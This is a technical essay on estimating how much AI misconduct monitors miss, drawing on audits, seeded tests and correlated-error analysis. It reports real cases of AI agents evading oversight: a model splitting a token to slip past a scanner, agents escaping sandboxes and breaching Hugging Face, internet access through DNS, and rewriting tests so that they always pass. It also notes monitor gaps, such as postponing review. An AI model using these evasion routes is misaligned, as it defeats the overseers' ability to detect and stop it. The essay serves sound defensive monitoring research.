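This kind of selection doesn't necessarily bias precision. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if doctors decide whom to examine purely by the test result. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, the predictive values can be biased too. So if the coding agent's reviewers had skipped flagged tasks from teams they trusted, even the 20% could be biased.

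Suppose the reviewers also read a random 5% of the unflagged tasks, 4,950 in all, and find misconduct in three. Because they read every flagged task but only one in 20 of the others, each of these three cases stands for about 20. A sensitivity of 98.5%, calculated by dividing the 200 cases the monitor flagged by the 203 known cases, is therefore an overstatement.

Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, researchers take the proportion of verified patients who have the disease and use it to calculate how many unverified patients to expect with it. They do this separately for each test result. For the monitor, let T⁺ and T⁻ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged tasks, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the shares of misconduct among the tasks that reviewers read in each group. Then

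sensitivity = p⁺T⁺ / (p⁺T⁺ + p⁻T⁻).

With the figures from the example,

sensitivity = (0.2 × 1,000) / (0.2 × 1,000 + 3/4,950 × 99,000) = 200/260 ≈ 77%.

About 60 cases went unflagged. The correction also lowers the false-alarm rate. The monitor flagged 800 of the 5,747 harmless tasks that reviewers read, or 14%, but only 800 of the roughly 99,740 harmless tasks in the whole record, or 0.8%.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the tasks the reviewers read resemble the ones they didn't read. Choosing tasks at random ensures this, apart from chance differences. Suppose the reviewers read 100 unflagged tasks that employees had complained about and found misconduct in three. The formula would give 2,970 missed cases, but that estimate would be meaningless because people complain about tasks that went wrong, and those aren't typical of unflagged tasks.

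The method also works for monitors with more than two verdicts. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies it to a breast cancer test that can return "positive", "negative" or "suspect". A monitor that sometimes reports "uncertain" likewise needs a third group with its own sample.

### What an audit of 4,950 tasks can establish

Another random draw might easily have contained two bad tasks or four, and the estimated sensitivity would then have been 83% or 71%. A safety case therefore needs a bound as well as an estimate. To find one, we ask how many missed cases there would have to be before a sample with three or fewer became a one-in-20 event. With 155 missed cases, the sample would contain 7.75 on average, and the Poisson formula for rare events gives the probability of finding at most three:

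e^(−7.75) × (1 + 7.75 + 7.75²/2 + 7.75³/6) ≈ 0.05.

The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the monitor missed at most about 155 cases, so its sensitivity is at least about 56% (200/355).

If the reviewers find no bad tasks, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the number of bad tasks among those the monitor didn't flag. When a share p of the unflagged tasks is bad, a random sample of n tasks contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a sample of 4,950 from 99,000 unflagged tasks, the bound is 3/4,950 × 99,000 = 60 bad tasks.

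| Bad tasks found among 4,950 | Estimated missed | Estimated sensitivity | Missed, 95% upper bound | Sensitivity, 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60 | 77% |
| 1 | 20 | 91% | 95 | 68% |
| 3 | 60 | 77% | 155 | 56% |
| 10 | 200 | 50% | 339 | 37% |

The audit found nothing, but a developer who therefore reports that the monitor misses nothing may be overstating the monitor's sensitivity by 23 percentage points. The audit is still far better evidence than the flags alone, which were compatible with 1,800 missed cases and a sensitivity of 10%. If the monitor had missed that many, the audit sample would have contained about 90 bad tasks.

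The simulation study that discusses the PSA test found that the statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives (missed cases). As the table shows, this is a problem for a good monitor because the fewer cases it misses, the more the estimate depends on one or two that happened to be sampled.

### Rarer misconduct needs a larger audit

The 4,950 tasks gave a useful bound only because the monitor had caught 200 cases. If it had caught 20 in the same number of tasks, 60 missed cases would mean a sensitivity of 25%. To support the original lower bound, the developer would have to show that the monitor missed at most six cases per 100,000 tasks, which takes a clean sample ten times as large. The next table gives the number of unflagged tasks that reviewers must read, without finding any misconduct, to support each bound.

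| Confirmed flags per 100,000 tasks | Audit for sensitivity of at least 77% | Audit for sensitivity of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,950 | 13,400 |
| 20 | 49,500 | 134,000 |
| 2 | 495,000 | 1,340,000 |

These figures assume that the sample is a small part of the record. If the reviewers read a large part of it, they need somewhat fewer tasks. At ten minutes per task, the audit in the top-left cell takes 825 hours and the one below it takes 8,250.

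These figures are also minimums, because even a good monitor usually misses something. Suppose the monitor's true sensitivity is 95% and reviewers read 13,400 unflagged tasks to support a claim of 90%. The monitor will have missed about ten or eleven cases, and the sample has a more than 75% chance of including at least one. If it does, the developer will have to read more tasks or make a weaker claim.

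Sampling more heavily where misconduct seems likely can improve the estimate there, but it leaves more uncertainty about the remaining tasks. Suppose the agent edited test files in 9,000 of the unflagged tasks and not in the other 90,000. Reviewers read 2,250 of the 9,000 and 2,700 of the 90,000, for the same total of 4,950 as an even 5% sample. If they find 12 bad tasks in the smaller group, each represents four, which gives a fairly stable estimate of 48 missed cases in that group. If they find none in the larger group, the upper bound there is 100 missed cases by the rule of three. With an even 5% sample, they would have read 4,500 tasks from the larger group, and finding none would have given an upper bound of 60.

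### What the auditors must be able to see

This arithmetic is valid only if the auditors' verdicts are correct. To measure the monitor's misses, auditors must be able to recognise misconduct that the monitor cannot. If the monitor reads the chain of thought and misses misconduct that the agent never wrote about, auditors who read the same text will miss it too. They will find nothing in 4,950 tasks, or in 49,500, and the rule of three will bound only the rate of misconduct that a reader of the text could have noticed. The auditors need other material, such as the repository before and after the task or network records from another machine. Even then, they may share the monitor's errors for less obvious reasons.

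If the auditors recognise only half of the misconduct in their sample, the three cases they found imply 120 missed cases instead of 60, and the monitor's estimated sensitivity drops from 77% to 63%. A developer can measure the auditors' sensitivity by planting known cases in their sample. If they find 16 of 20 planted cases, their sensitivity is about 80%, and the estimate of 60 missed cases becomes 60/0.8 = 75. This correction is accurate only to the extent that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

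False alarms by the auditors distort the estimate just as much. If they wrongly judge one harmless task in 1,000 to be bad, they will report about five in the sample, and the formula will scale those up to nearly 100 missed cases that never occurred. Someone therefore has to confirm every task the auditors report as bad against the records before scaling up the count. This is especially important when a language model does the first reading.

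### Seeded tests for rare misconduct

For misconduct that occurs twice in 100,000 tasks, a seeded test takes much less work than a random audit because the testers make as many cases as they need. If they plant 59 cases and the monitor flags them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity to that kind of case is at least 95%, since a monitor with a lower sensitivity would flag all 59 less than one time in 20. This number doesn't depend on how rare the misconduct is in ordinary work. In the earlier seeded test, the monitor flagged 45 of 50 cases, which supports a lower bound of about 80%.

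A seeded test cannot measure prevalence or precision. Medical researchers sometimes recruit sick and healthy people separately, and *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, points out that such a sample contains no information about how probable the disease is. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.8% false-alarm rate would have 99% precision in a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless tasks. In the coding agent's ordinary work, where bad tasks are much rarer, about one flag in five would be correct at the same rates.

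The chapter also warns of spectrum bias. Researchers who recruit the two groups separately tend to choose clearer cases than doctors see in practice, and testers who plant misconduct can easily do the same. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of planted test deletions but only 20% of planted rewrites that make a test always pass. The detection rate testers report will then depend on the mixture they plant. It will be 95% if they plant only deletions and 57.5% if they plant equal numbers of both.

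The developer can use the confirmed flags to estimate the monitor's overall sensitivity on real work. Suppose 190 of the 200 were deletions and 10 were rewrites. Dividing each count by the sensitivity for its type gives 190/0.95 = 200 real deletions and 10/0.2 = 50 real rewrites. The monitor therefore caught 200 of 250 cases, or 80%. A random 5% sample would include two or three of the 50 missed cases, and the auditors found three, so the two methods give consistent results.

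That agreement is valuable because the audit could have contradicted the seeded test. If the auditors had found ten bad tasks, or three of a type that nobody had planted, the developer would have learned that the planted cases were easier than the real ones or omitted a type of bad task. A type that the monitor never flags adds nothing to the confirmed flags, so the division cannot reveal it. Even a small random audit is worth running alongside a seeded test, although it cannot determine the monitor's sensitivity by itself.

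Misconduct spread over many steps is particularly hard to imitate in a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Each step could pass as harmless, so a monitor might flag every command planted in a test and still miss a sequence like this one. OpenAI concludes that tests should use tasks of the same kind and length as those in real deployment.

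Testers can also provoke misconduct instead of planting it, by putting the agent in a tempting situation. The agent may then recognise the test and behave differently than it does in real work. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates differed. The same may be true of monitors. If one monitor flags 90 provoked cases and another flags 60 of the same set, the first is probably better in real work too, but these counts don't give either monitor's sensitivity there.

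### OpenAI's monitoring system of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described the layers of its internal monitoring system and listed three ways to evaluate it: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

The model-based reviewer receives the same context the agent had. According to NDTV Profit, in frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic it checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for these workloads. On sensitive workloads, the automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before alerting a person.

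A case has to get through every layer to reach a responder, so the misses add up. If the four automated layers (probes, reviewer, investigative agent and automated investigation) passed on 95%, 90%, 90% and 95% of the real misconduct they received, the whole system would pass on about 73%. OpenAI has not published such figures. A seeded test should therefore count how many planted cases end in an alert, because the system can miss many cases even when one layer performs well.

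OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged traffic, which adds almost nothing as a safeguard. If the probes miss one bad case in 20, the sample recovers one in 20 of those, which raises the share of bad cases that reach the reviewer from 95% to 95.25%. The sample also serves as the random audit described above, and each bad case it turns up represents 20 that the probes missed. But the reviewer judges the sample, so the audit counts only the bad cases that the reviewer can recognise.

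Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so the 5% sample provides no information about them. The reviewer is the first layer there, and measuring its misses requires someone with other evidence to read a sample of the traffic it passed. An audit of current internal traffic could do this if the auditors drew at random from what the reviewer had not flagged and reported how many tasks they read and how many were bad. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI's text gives no numerical detection rates. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had conceded that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives in its earlier monitoring of open-ended real traffic. According to the same report, the monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier for the monitor.

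In the October account, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those built on its sibling models Terra and Luna, Diario TI reports. If the monitors read the same transcripts, this comparison does not require knowing how many transcripts were bad, because that number cancels out of the ratio between their detection rates. OpenAI adds that part of Sol's advantage arose because OpenAI engineers had optimised the monitoring instructions for it, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models.

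### Traffic that the monitor never read

A monitor can have high sensitivity on the traffic it reads while much misconduct takes place in traffic it doesn't read. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company test separate claims, including that monitors are in place wherever the company uses its models internally and that they would detect a rogue deployment. If misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, overall sensitivity is the share of traffic monitored times the sensitivity on that traffic.

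OpenAI's monitors now cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent three weeks in July and August attacking the system before the expansion. They found that from May to July the monitor may have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to review, Diario TI reports, because it did not check the points at which an agent summarises its earlier work. With 90% coverage, a monitor that caught 77% of the problems in the traffic it reviewed would catch about 69% overall.

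The real loss could be larger, since misconduct may not be spread evenly. The monitor ran only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The two organisations describe the exercise as a pilot and did not test the later changes. Auditors should draw their sample from the agents' records rather than from the monitor's list of unflagged tasks, which may omit tasks the monitor never read.

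### The Hugging Face replay and the September alert

OpenAI also tested the strengthened monitors on the behaviour recorded during the July attack on Hugging Face. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune reports that OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene. Diario TI points out that the company carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

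OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors in the evaluations where the attack began, so it is unlikely to have chosen the incident because the monitors had caught it. This strengthens the replay as evidence about sensitivity, but a single success is still weak evidence of how often a monitor catches such attacks. Even if the engineers had never seen the incident, a monitor that caught only one in 20 such attacks would have had a 5% chance of passing the replay, so the 95% lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity is 5%.

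The engineers had also expanded the system in response to this incident. They knew how the agents had escaped, so they could have adjusted the monitors until the replay triggered an alert, and a failed replay would probably have led to more adjustments. The alert is therefore weaker evidence than an alert on an attack they had not seen. It does show that the recorded behaviour contained enough information for a monitor to detect the escape in time. A reviewer could ask for the same replay with the July version of the monitors, to find out how much of the improvement came from strengthening them and how much from switching them on.

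In an earlier replay, OpenAI took the model that had split the token, which it had since paused, and put it back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. These caught considerably more misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same act on each run. If the model misbehaves in 12 of 20 reruns and the monitor flags 9 of those, its sensitivity is 9/12, because the other eight runs contained nothing to detect. The severity ratings also need a second look. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model could reach, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

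The September alert, about the model that reached the internet through DNS queries, came from a live training run. Nobody could have tuned the monitors to that event, so their success is better evidence that they can detect something new, and within 15 minutes. But it can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because the event became a known example when the monitors caught it. If they had missed three similar escapes, the published record might look the same. The speed also doesn't apply to every workload. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's alerts can wake someone at any hour only for frontier training, and the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic.

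A developer with several past incidents can learn more from replaying them by holding some back when strengthening the monitor. With five incidents, engineers could strengthen the monitor using four and replay the fifth. They would then start again from the old version and hold back a different incident, until each has been held back once. If the monitor caught the held-back incident all five times, that would support a sensitivity of at least 55% for the kinds of incidents people have already discovered.

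## Checking whether two lines of evidence fail together

A developer who doubts a monitor's sensitivity can add a second monitor or have a person review the same tasks. The second reviewer may catch what the monitor misses, and its verdicts can serve as labels for testing the monitor. Both benefits depend on the two making different mistakes. A copy of the monitor would give the same verdict on every task, so it would catch nothing new, and using its verdicts to test the original would still be circular.

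Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards or checks fail together because they share a weakness. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers search systematically for shared weaknesses, and a reviewer can do the same for monitors.

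### The share of misconduct that both miss

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of the misconduct. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p² of it. If they always miss the same cases, both miss p, which is p(1 − p) more. The correlation ρ is the fraction of this possible excess that actually occurs, so the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For two monitors that each miss 10%, the formula gives these results:

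| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Share of one monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A weaker monitor can be the better addition if its errors are independent of the existing monitor's. If the existing monitor misses 10% of the misconduct, adding an independent monitor that misses 40% leaves 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% undetected. Adding one that misses only 10% leaves 5.5% undetected if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing monitor's.

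Correlated errors do even more damage when one monitor supplies the labels for testing the other. Suppose each monitor misses half of the misconduct, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and neither raises false alarms. The share of misconduct that both catch is 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 45%. A developer who counts only what the second monitor flags as misconduct will find that the first caught 45 of every 50 cases, and will report a sensitivity of 90% instead of the true 50%. This validation could pass the removal test, because the developer may never have used the second monitor's verdicts to certify the agent.

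To measure the correlation between two monitors' misses, testers can run both monitors on the same planted cases. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 200 cases. If their misses were independent, the expected number of cases missed by both would be two. If both miss the same 11 cases, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, and the correlation ρ is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5.

A small test gives only weak evidence that two monitors fail independently. In the earlier seeded test, the monitor missed five of 50 cases. Even if a new monitor caught all five, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate for such cases would be 55%, the same as for the five held-back incidents. If the new monitor also misses 10% of cases overall, the correlation between the two monitors' misses could still be almost 0.4. Testers can save effort by collecting many cases that the existing monitor missed and running the new monitor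 on them.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on separately written programs failing independently. Some supporters also wanted to test two versions by running both on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had done this and so could have missed any error that both versions shared.

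For an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each so that a common test would not filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

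Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Programs written at different sites still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line.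 About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the result extends to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

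Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures in programs that must almost never fail. The same problem arises at much lower levels of reliability. If two monitors each miss 1% of the misconduct and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 0.01%. By the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 planted cases without a joint miss to confirm a rate that low.

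### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs the joint failure rate is the average of θ². If failures were independent, the rate would be the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

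For example, suppose that 90% of the misconduct is easy to detect and a typical monitor misses 2% of it. The other 10% is hard, and a typical monitor misses 82% of that. Overall, each monitor misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%. Two monitors built by teams that never met both miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%,

compared with the 1% that independence predicts.

Majority voting hardly helps here. The majority of three such monitors is wrong in 9.3% of cases, and with many more monitors the rate rises back towards 10%, because most of them miss nearly every hard case. If a flag from any one of the three raises an alert, the miss rate falls to 5.5%, but reviewers must handle false alarms from all three. A developer would gain more from a monitor that tends to miss different cases, such as a script that compares the files instead of reading the command log.

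Disagreement between monitors is still a useful warning. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs gave different results. A developer could likewise send every task on which the monitors disagree to a person, although this would miss cases where both monitors are wrong.

### Two arguments for one claim

A safety case may support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse a claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long series of tests that the system passed, as judged by an oracle (a means of deciding whether each output was correct). The other is a proof that the program meets its specification. If each leg alone leaves 10% doubt, a developer can multiply the two doubts and claim 99% confidence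 only if the legs fail independently. A mistake in the specification may also have led to a mistake in the oracle, in which case both legs would fail together.

Littlewood and Wright built a probability model of an expert's beliefs about a safety case with two legs of evidence. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. They also found that adding a second leg can reduce overall confidence even when that leg entirely supports the claim. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

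An invented example about the coding agent's monitor shows how favorable evidence can lower confidence. The monitor counts as good if its sensitivity is at least 90%. Testers plant misconduct for a seeded test, auditors read a large sample of unflagged tasks, and both groups work from the same written list of types of misconduct. A reviewer estimates a 0.8 probability that the list is complete. She estimates that the probability that the monitor is good is 0.8 if the list is complete, but only 0.3 if it isn't, because the engineers also used the list to build the monitor.

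Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that any system will pass a check against an incorrect specification. The table uses a similar assumption, that with an incomplete list the monitor always passes the seeded test and the audit always finds nothing. If the list is complete, a poor monitor has a small chance of passing the seeded test, and the audit is certain to find something the monitor missed. Even a good monitor misses a few cases, so the audit finds nothing only a quarter of the time.

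| List | Monitor | Starting probability | Chance of passing seeded test | Chance of clean audit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Good | 0.64 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| Complete | Poor | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | Good | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.060 |
| Incomplete | Poor | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0.140 |

The reviewer starts with a probability of 0.70 that the monitor is good. Passing the seeded test raises this to 0.70/0.856, or 82%. An audit that then finds nothing lowers it to 0.22/0.36, or 61%, because the clean audit makes it more likely that the auditors don't know what to look for, which also weakens the evidence from the seeded test. If they had found at least one missed case, the reviewer would know that the list was complete, and her confidence in the monitor would have risen to 97%.

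A clean result from a different audit could have raised confidence in the monitor. Suppose the auditors used their own definition of misconduct and records that the testers had not used. Suppose also that a good monitor would pass their audit with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.1, whether or not the testers' list was complete. Passing would then raise confidence from 82% to about 98%. If every monitor would pass the audit, a pass would leave confidence at 82%.

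### Language models that make the same errors

Many monitors and automated reviewers are language models, so a developer may try to make their errors independent by choosing models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. One dataset covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

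When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A reviewer therefore can't treat the fact that two models come from different companies as evidence that they fail independently.

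This measure doesn't apply directly to monitors that either flag a task or don't, since two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. The reviewer needs to know how often they are wrong on the same task. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

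Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. For the two monitors that each missed 20 of 200 planted cases, with 11 cases missed by both, the observed agreement is 182/200 = 0.91. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to its answers.

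Kim and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the answers of 39 others without a reference solution. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The researchers explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would make the same mistake, so judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

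Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest as the explanation, probably accounts for little of this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This evidence is correlational and comes largely from multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have surpassed. It justifies measuring how often any particular pair of monitors miss the same cases, but that rate can't be inferred from it.

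### When monitors share the same information

Monitors built on quite different models can also fail together because they receive the same misleading information. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight monitors judge whether each of 237 written solutions to 79 hard physics questions contained an error in its reasoning. In one condition the monitors saw only the question and the solution. In another they also saw the correct final answer, with a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

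The correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and the share of sound solutions left unflagged) from 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the gain in detecting errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where sensitivity rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, sensitivity fell by 8 points, though with so few solutions this could be chance. A rule that only compared final answers would have scored 0.89 while catching none of those 24.

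Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 solutions with a wrong final answer and told seven of the monitors that this answer was known to be correct. With this false reference, the share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. Without a reference, the monitors had correctly identified the first false step in 177 cases, but with the false reference they passed the solution as free of errors in 98 of those cases. The stronger monitors were no safer, and Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83% without a reference to 19% with the false one.

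The researchers also made the opposite change, presenting a wrong answer as correct for 50 sound solutions. The monitors' flag rate rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor attributed the error to a particular step in the reasoning. Developers could easily supply a false reference by accident. The team closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the official answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective.

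All seven monitors moved in the same direction in each comparison, which is a common-cause failure. These were ordinary physics errors, though, not attempts to deceive a monitor, and relying on a reference answer is reasonable if the reference is reliable. The coding agent's monitors could also have a common-cause failure. If both receive the message "all tests passed", and the agent has rewritten a test so that it always passes, both may approve the work. A tester can check for this by changing only that message on fixed transcripts and counting how many of each monitor's verdicts change.

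Monitors may also fail together because they lack the same information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports experiments in which models received misleading hints. In 11.8% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint in neither the answer nor the written reasoning, so a monitor that read only text could not have found the influence stated there. In just 0.5% of cases, they acknowledged it in the answer but not in the reasoning. A monitor that checks answers for such acknowledgements would therefore add almost nothing to one that already checks the reasoning, even if a different team built it on a different model.

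*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) suggests several reasons why a deciding factor may never appear in the text. The factor may subtly bias the reasoning, or the model may use it without mentioning it, for example by choosing the normal range for a thyroid test based on the patient's sex. The model may also reason about the factor internally and leave it out of what it writes. These are hypotheses, and how often each applies is not yet known.

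### Estimating what both monitors missed

If two monitors err independently, the overlap between their findings shows how much they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose reviewers confirm 40 cases of misconduct found by one monitor and 30 found by another, with 20 cases on both lists. The first monitor found 20 of the second's 30 cases, so its sensitivity is about two-thirds, and its 40 cases are about two-thirds of the total. The estimate is therefore

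40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different cases, so about ten remain undiscovered.

If the monitors' errors are positively correlated, 60 is an underestimate. Suppose there were 100 cases. The monitors' sensitivities would then be 40% and 30%, and independent monitors would have 12 cases in common. An overlap of 20 would mean a correlation of about 0.36, which is plausible for two monitors that read the same transcripts. We can't tell from the two lists whether this is the situation or whether there are 60 cases and no correlation. Misconduct that neither monitor could detect doesn't affect the estimate.

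Monitors with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one watches file changes and the other watches network traffic, they might share only five cases, and the formula would give 240. False alarms also distort the estimate. If ten of the first monitor's 40 cases were false alarms that the second didn't raise, the proper estimate would be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the cases before counting them, and they can use a random audit to check whether the estimate is plausible.

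### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, go further and estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who is ill. They apply both tests to everyone in two populations in which the disease is not equally common. There are six unknowns: a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate for each test, and a prevalence for each population. If the tests err independently, the share of people who test positive on both is

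prevalence × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate₁ × false-alarm rate₂.

Similar equations give the shares who test positive on only one test or on neither. The four shares in each population add up to one, so each population provides three independent equations, and the two populations provide the six needed.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the miss rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement is encouraging, but the culture results came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and because all 362 patients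 had tuberculosis, their results can't be used to check the tests' false-alarm rates.

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions. There must be at least two populations, and the tests must be equally accurate in each and conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once we know whether a person is ill, one test's result gives no further information about the other's. Hui and Walter think this is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing, since both tests look for a skin reaction on the arm.

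A developer could take ordinary coding tasks as one population and tasks designed to tempt the agent as the other. Misconduct would be more common in the tempting tasks, as the method requires. But if the agent also misbehaves more blatantly on those tasks, the monitors' sensitivities will differ between the populations and the estimates will be wrong.

The result can be very misleading if the monitors share their errors. Suppose both are copies of one monitor that catches half of the misconduct and never raises a false alarm. Every task then receives two flags or none. The method therefore estimates that both monitors have a sensitivity of 100% and that misconduct is half as common as it really is. The perfect fit doesn't reveal the mistake, because two monitors and two populations give as many unknowns as equations, and almost any data would fit exactly. A third population would give nine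 equations for seven unknowns, so a poor fit could expose some violations of the assumptions. But even a third population would not expose the copies, because their verdicts would still look like those of two perfect monitors.

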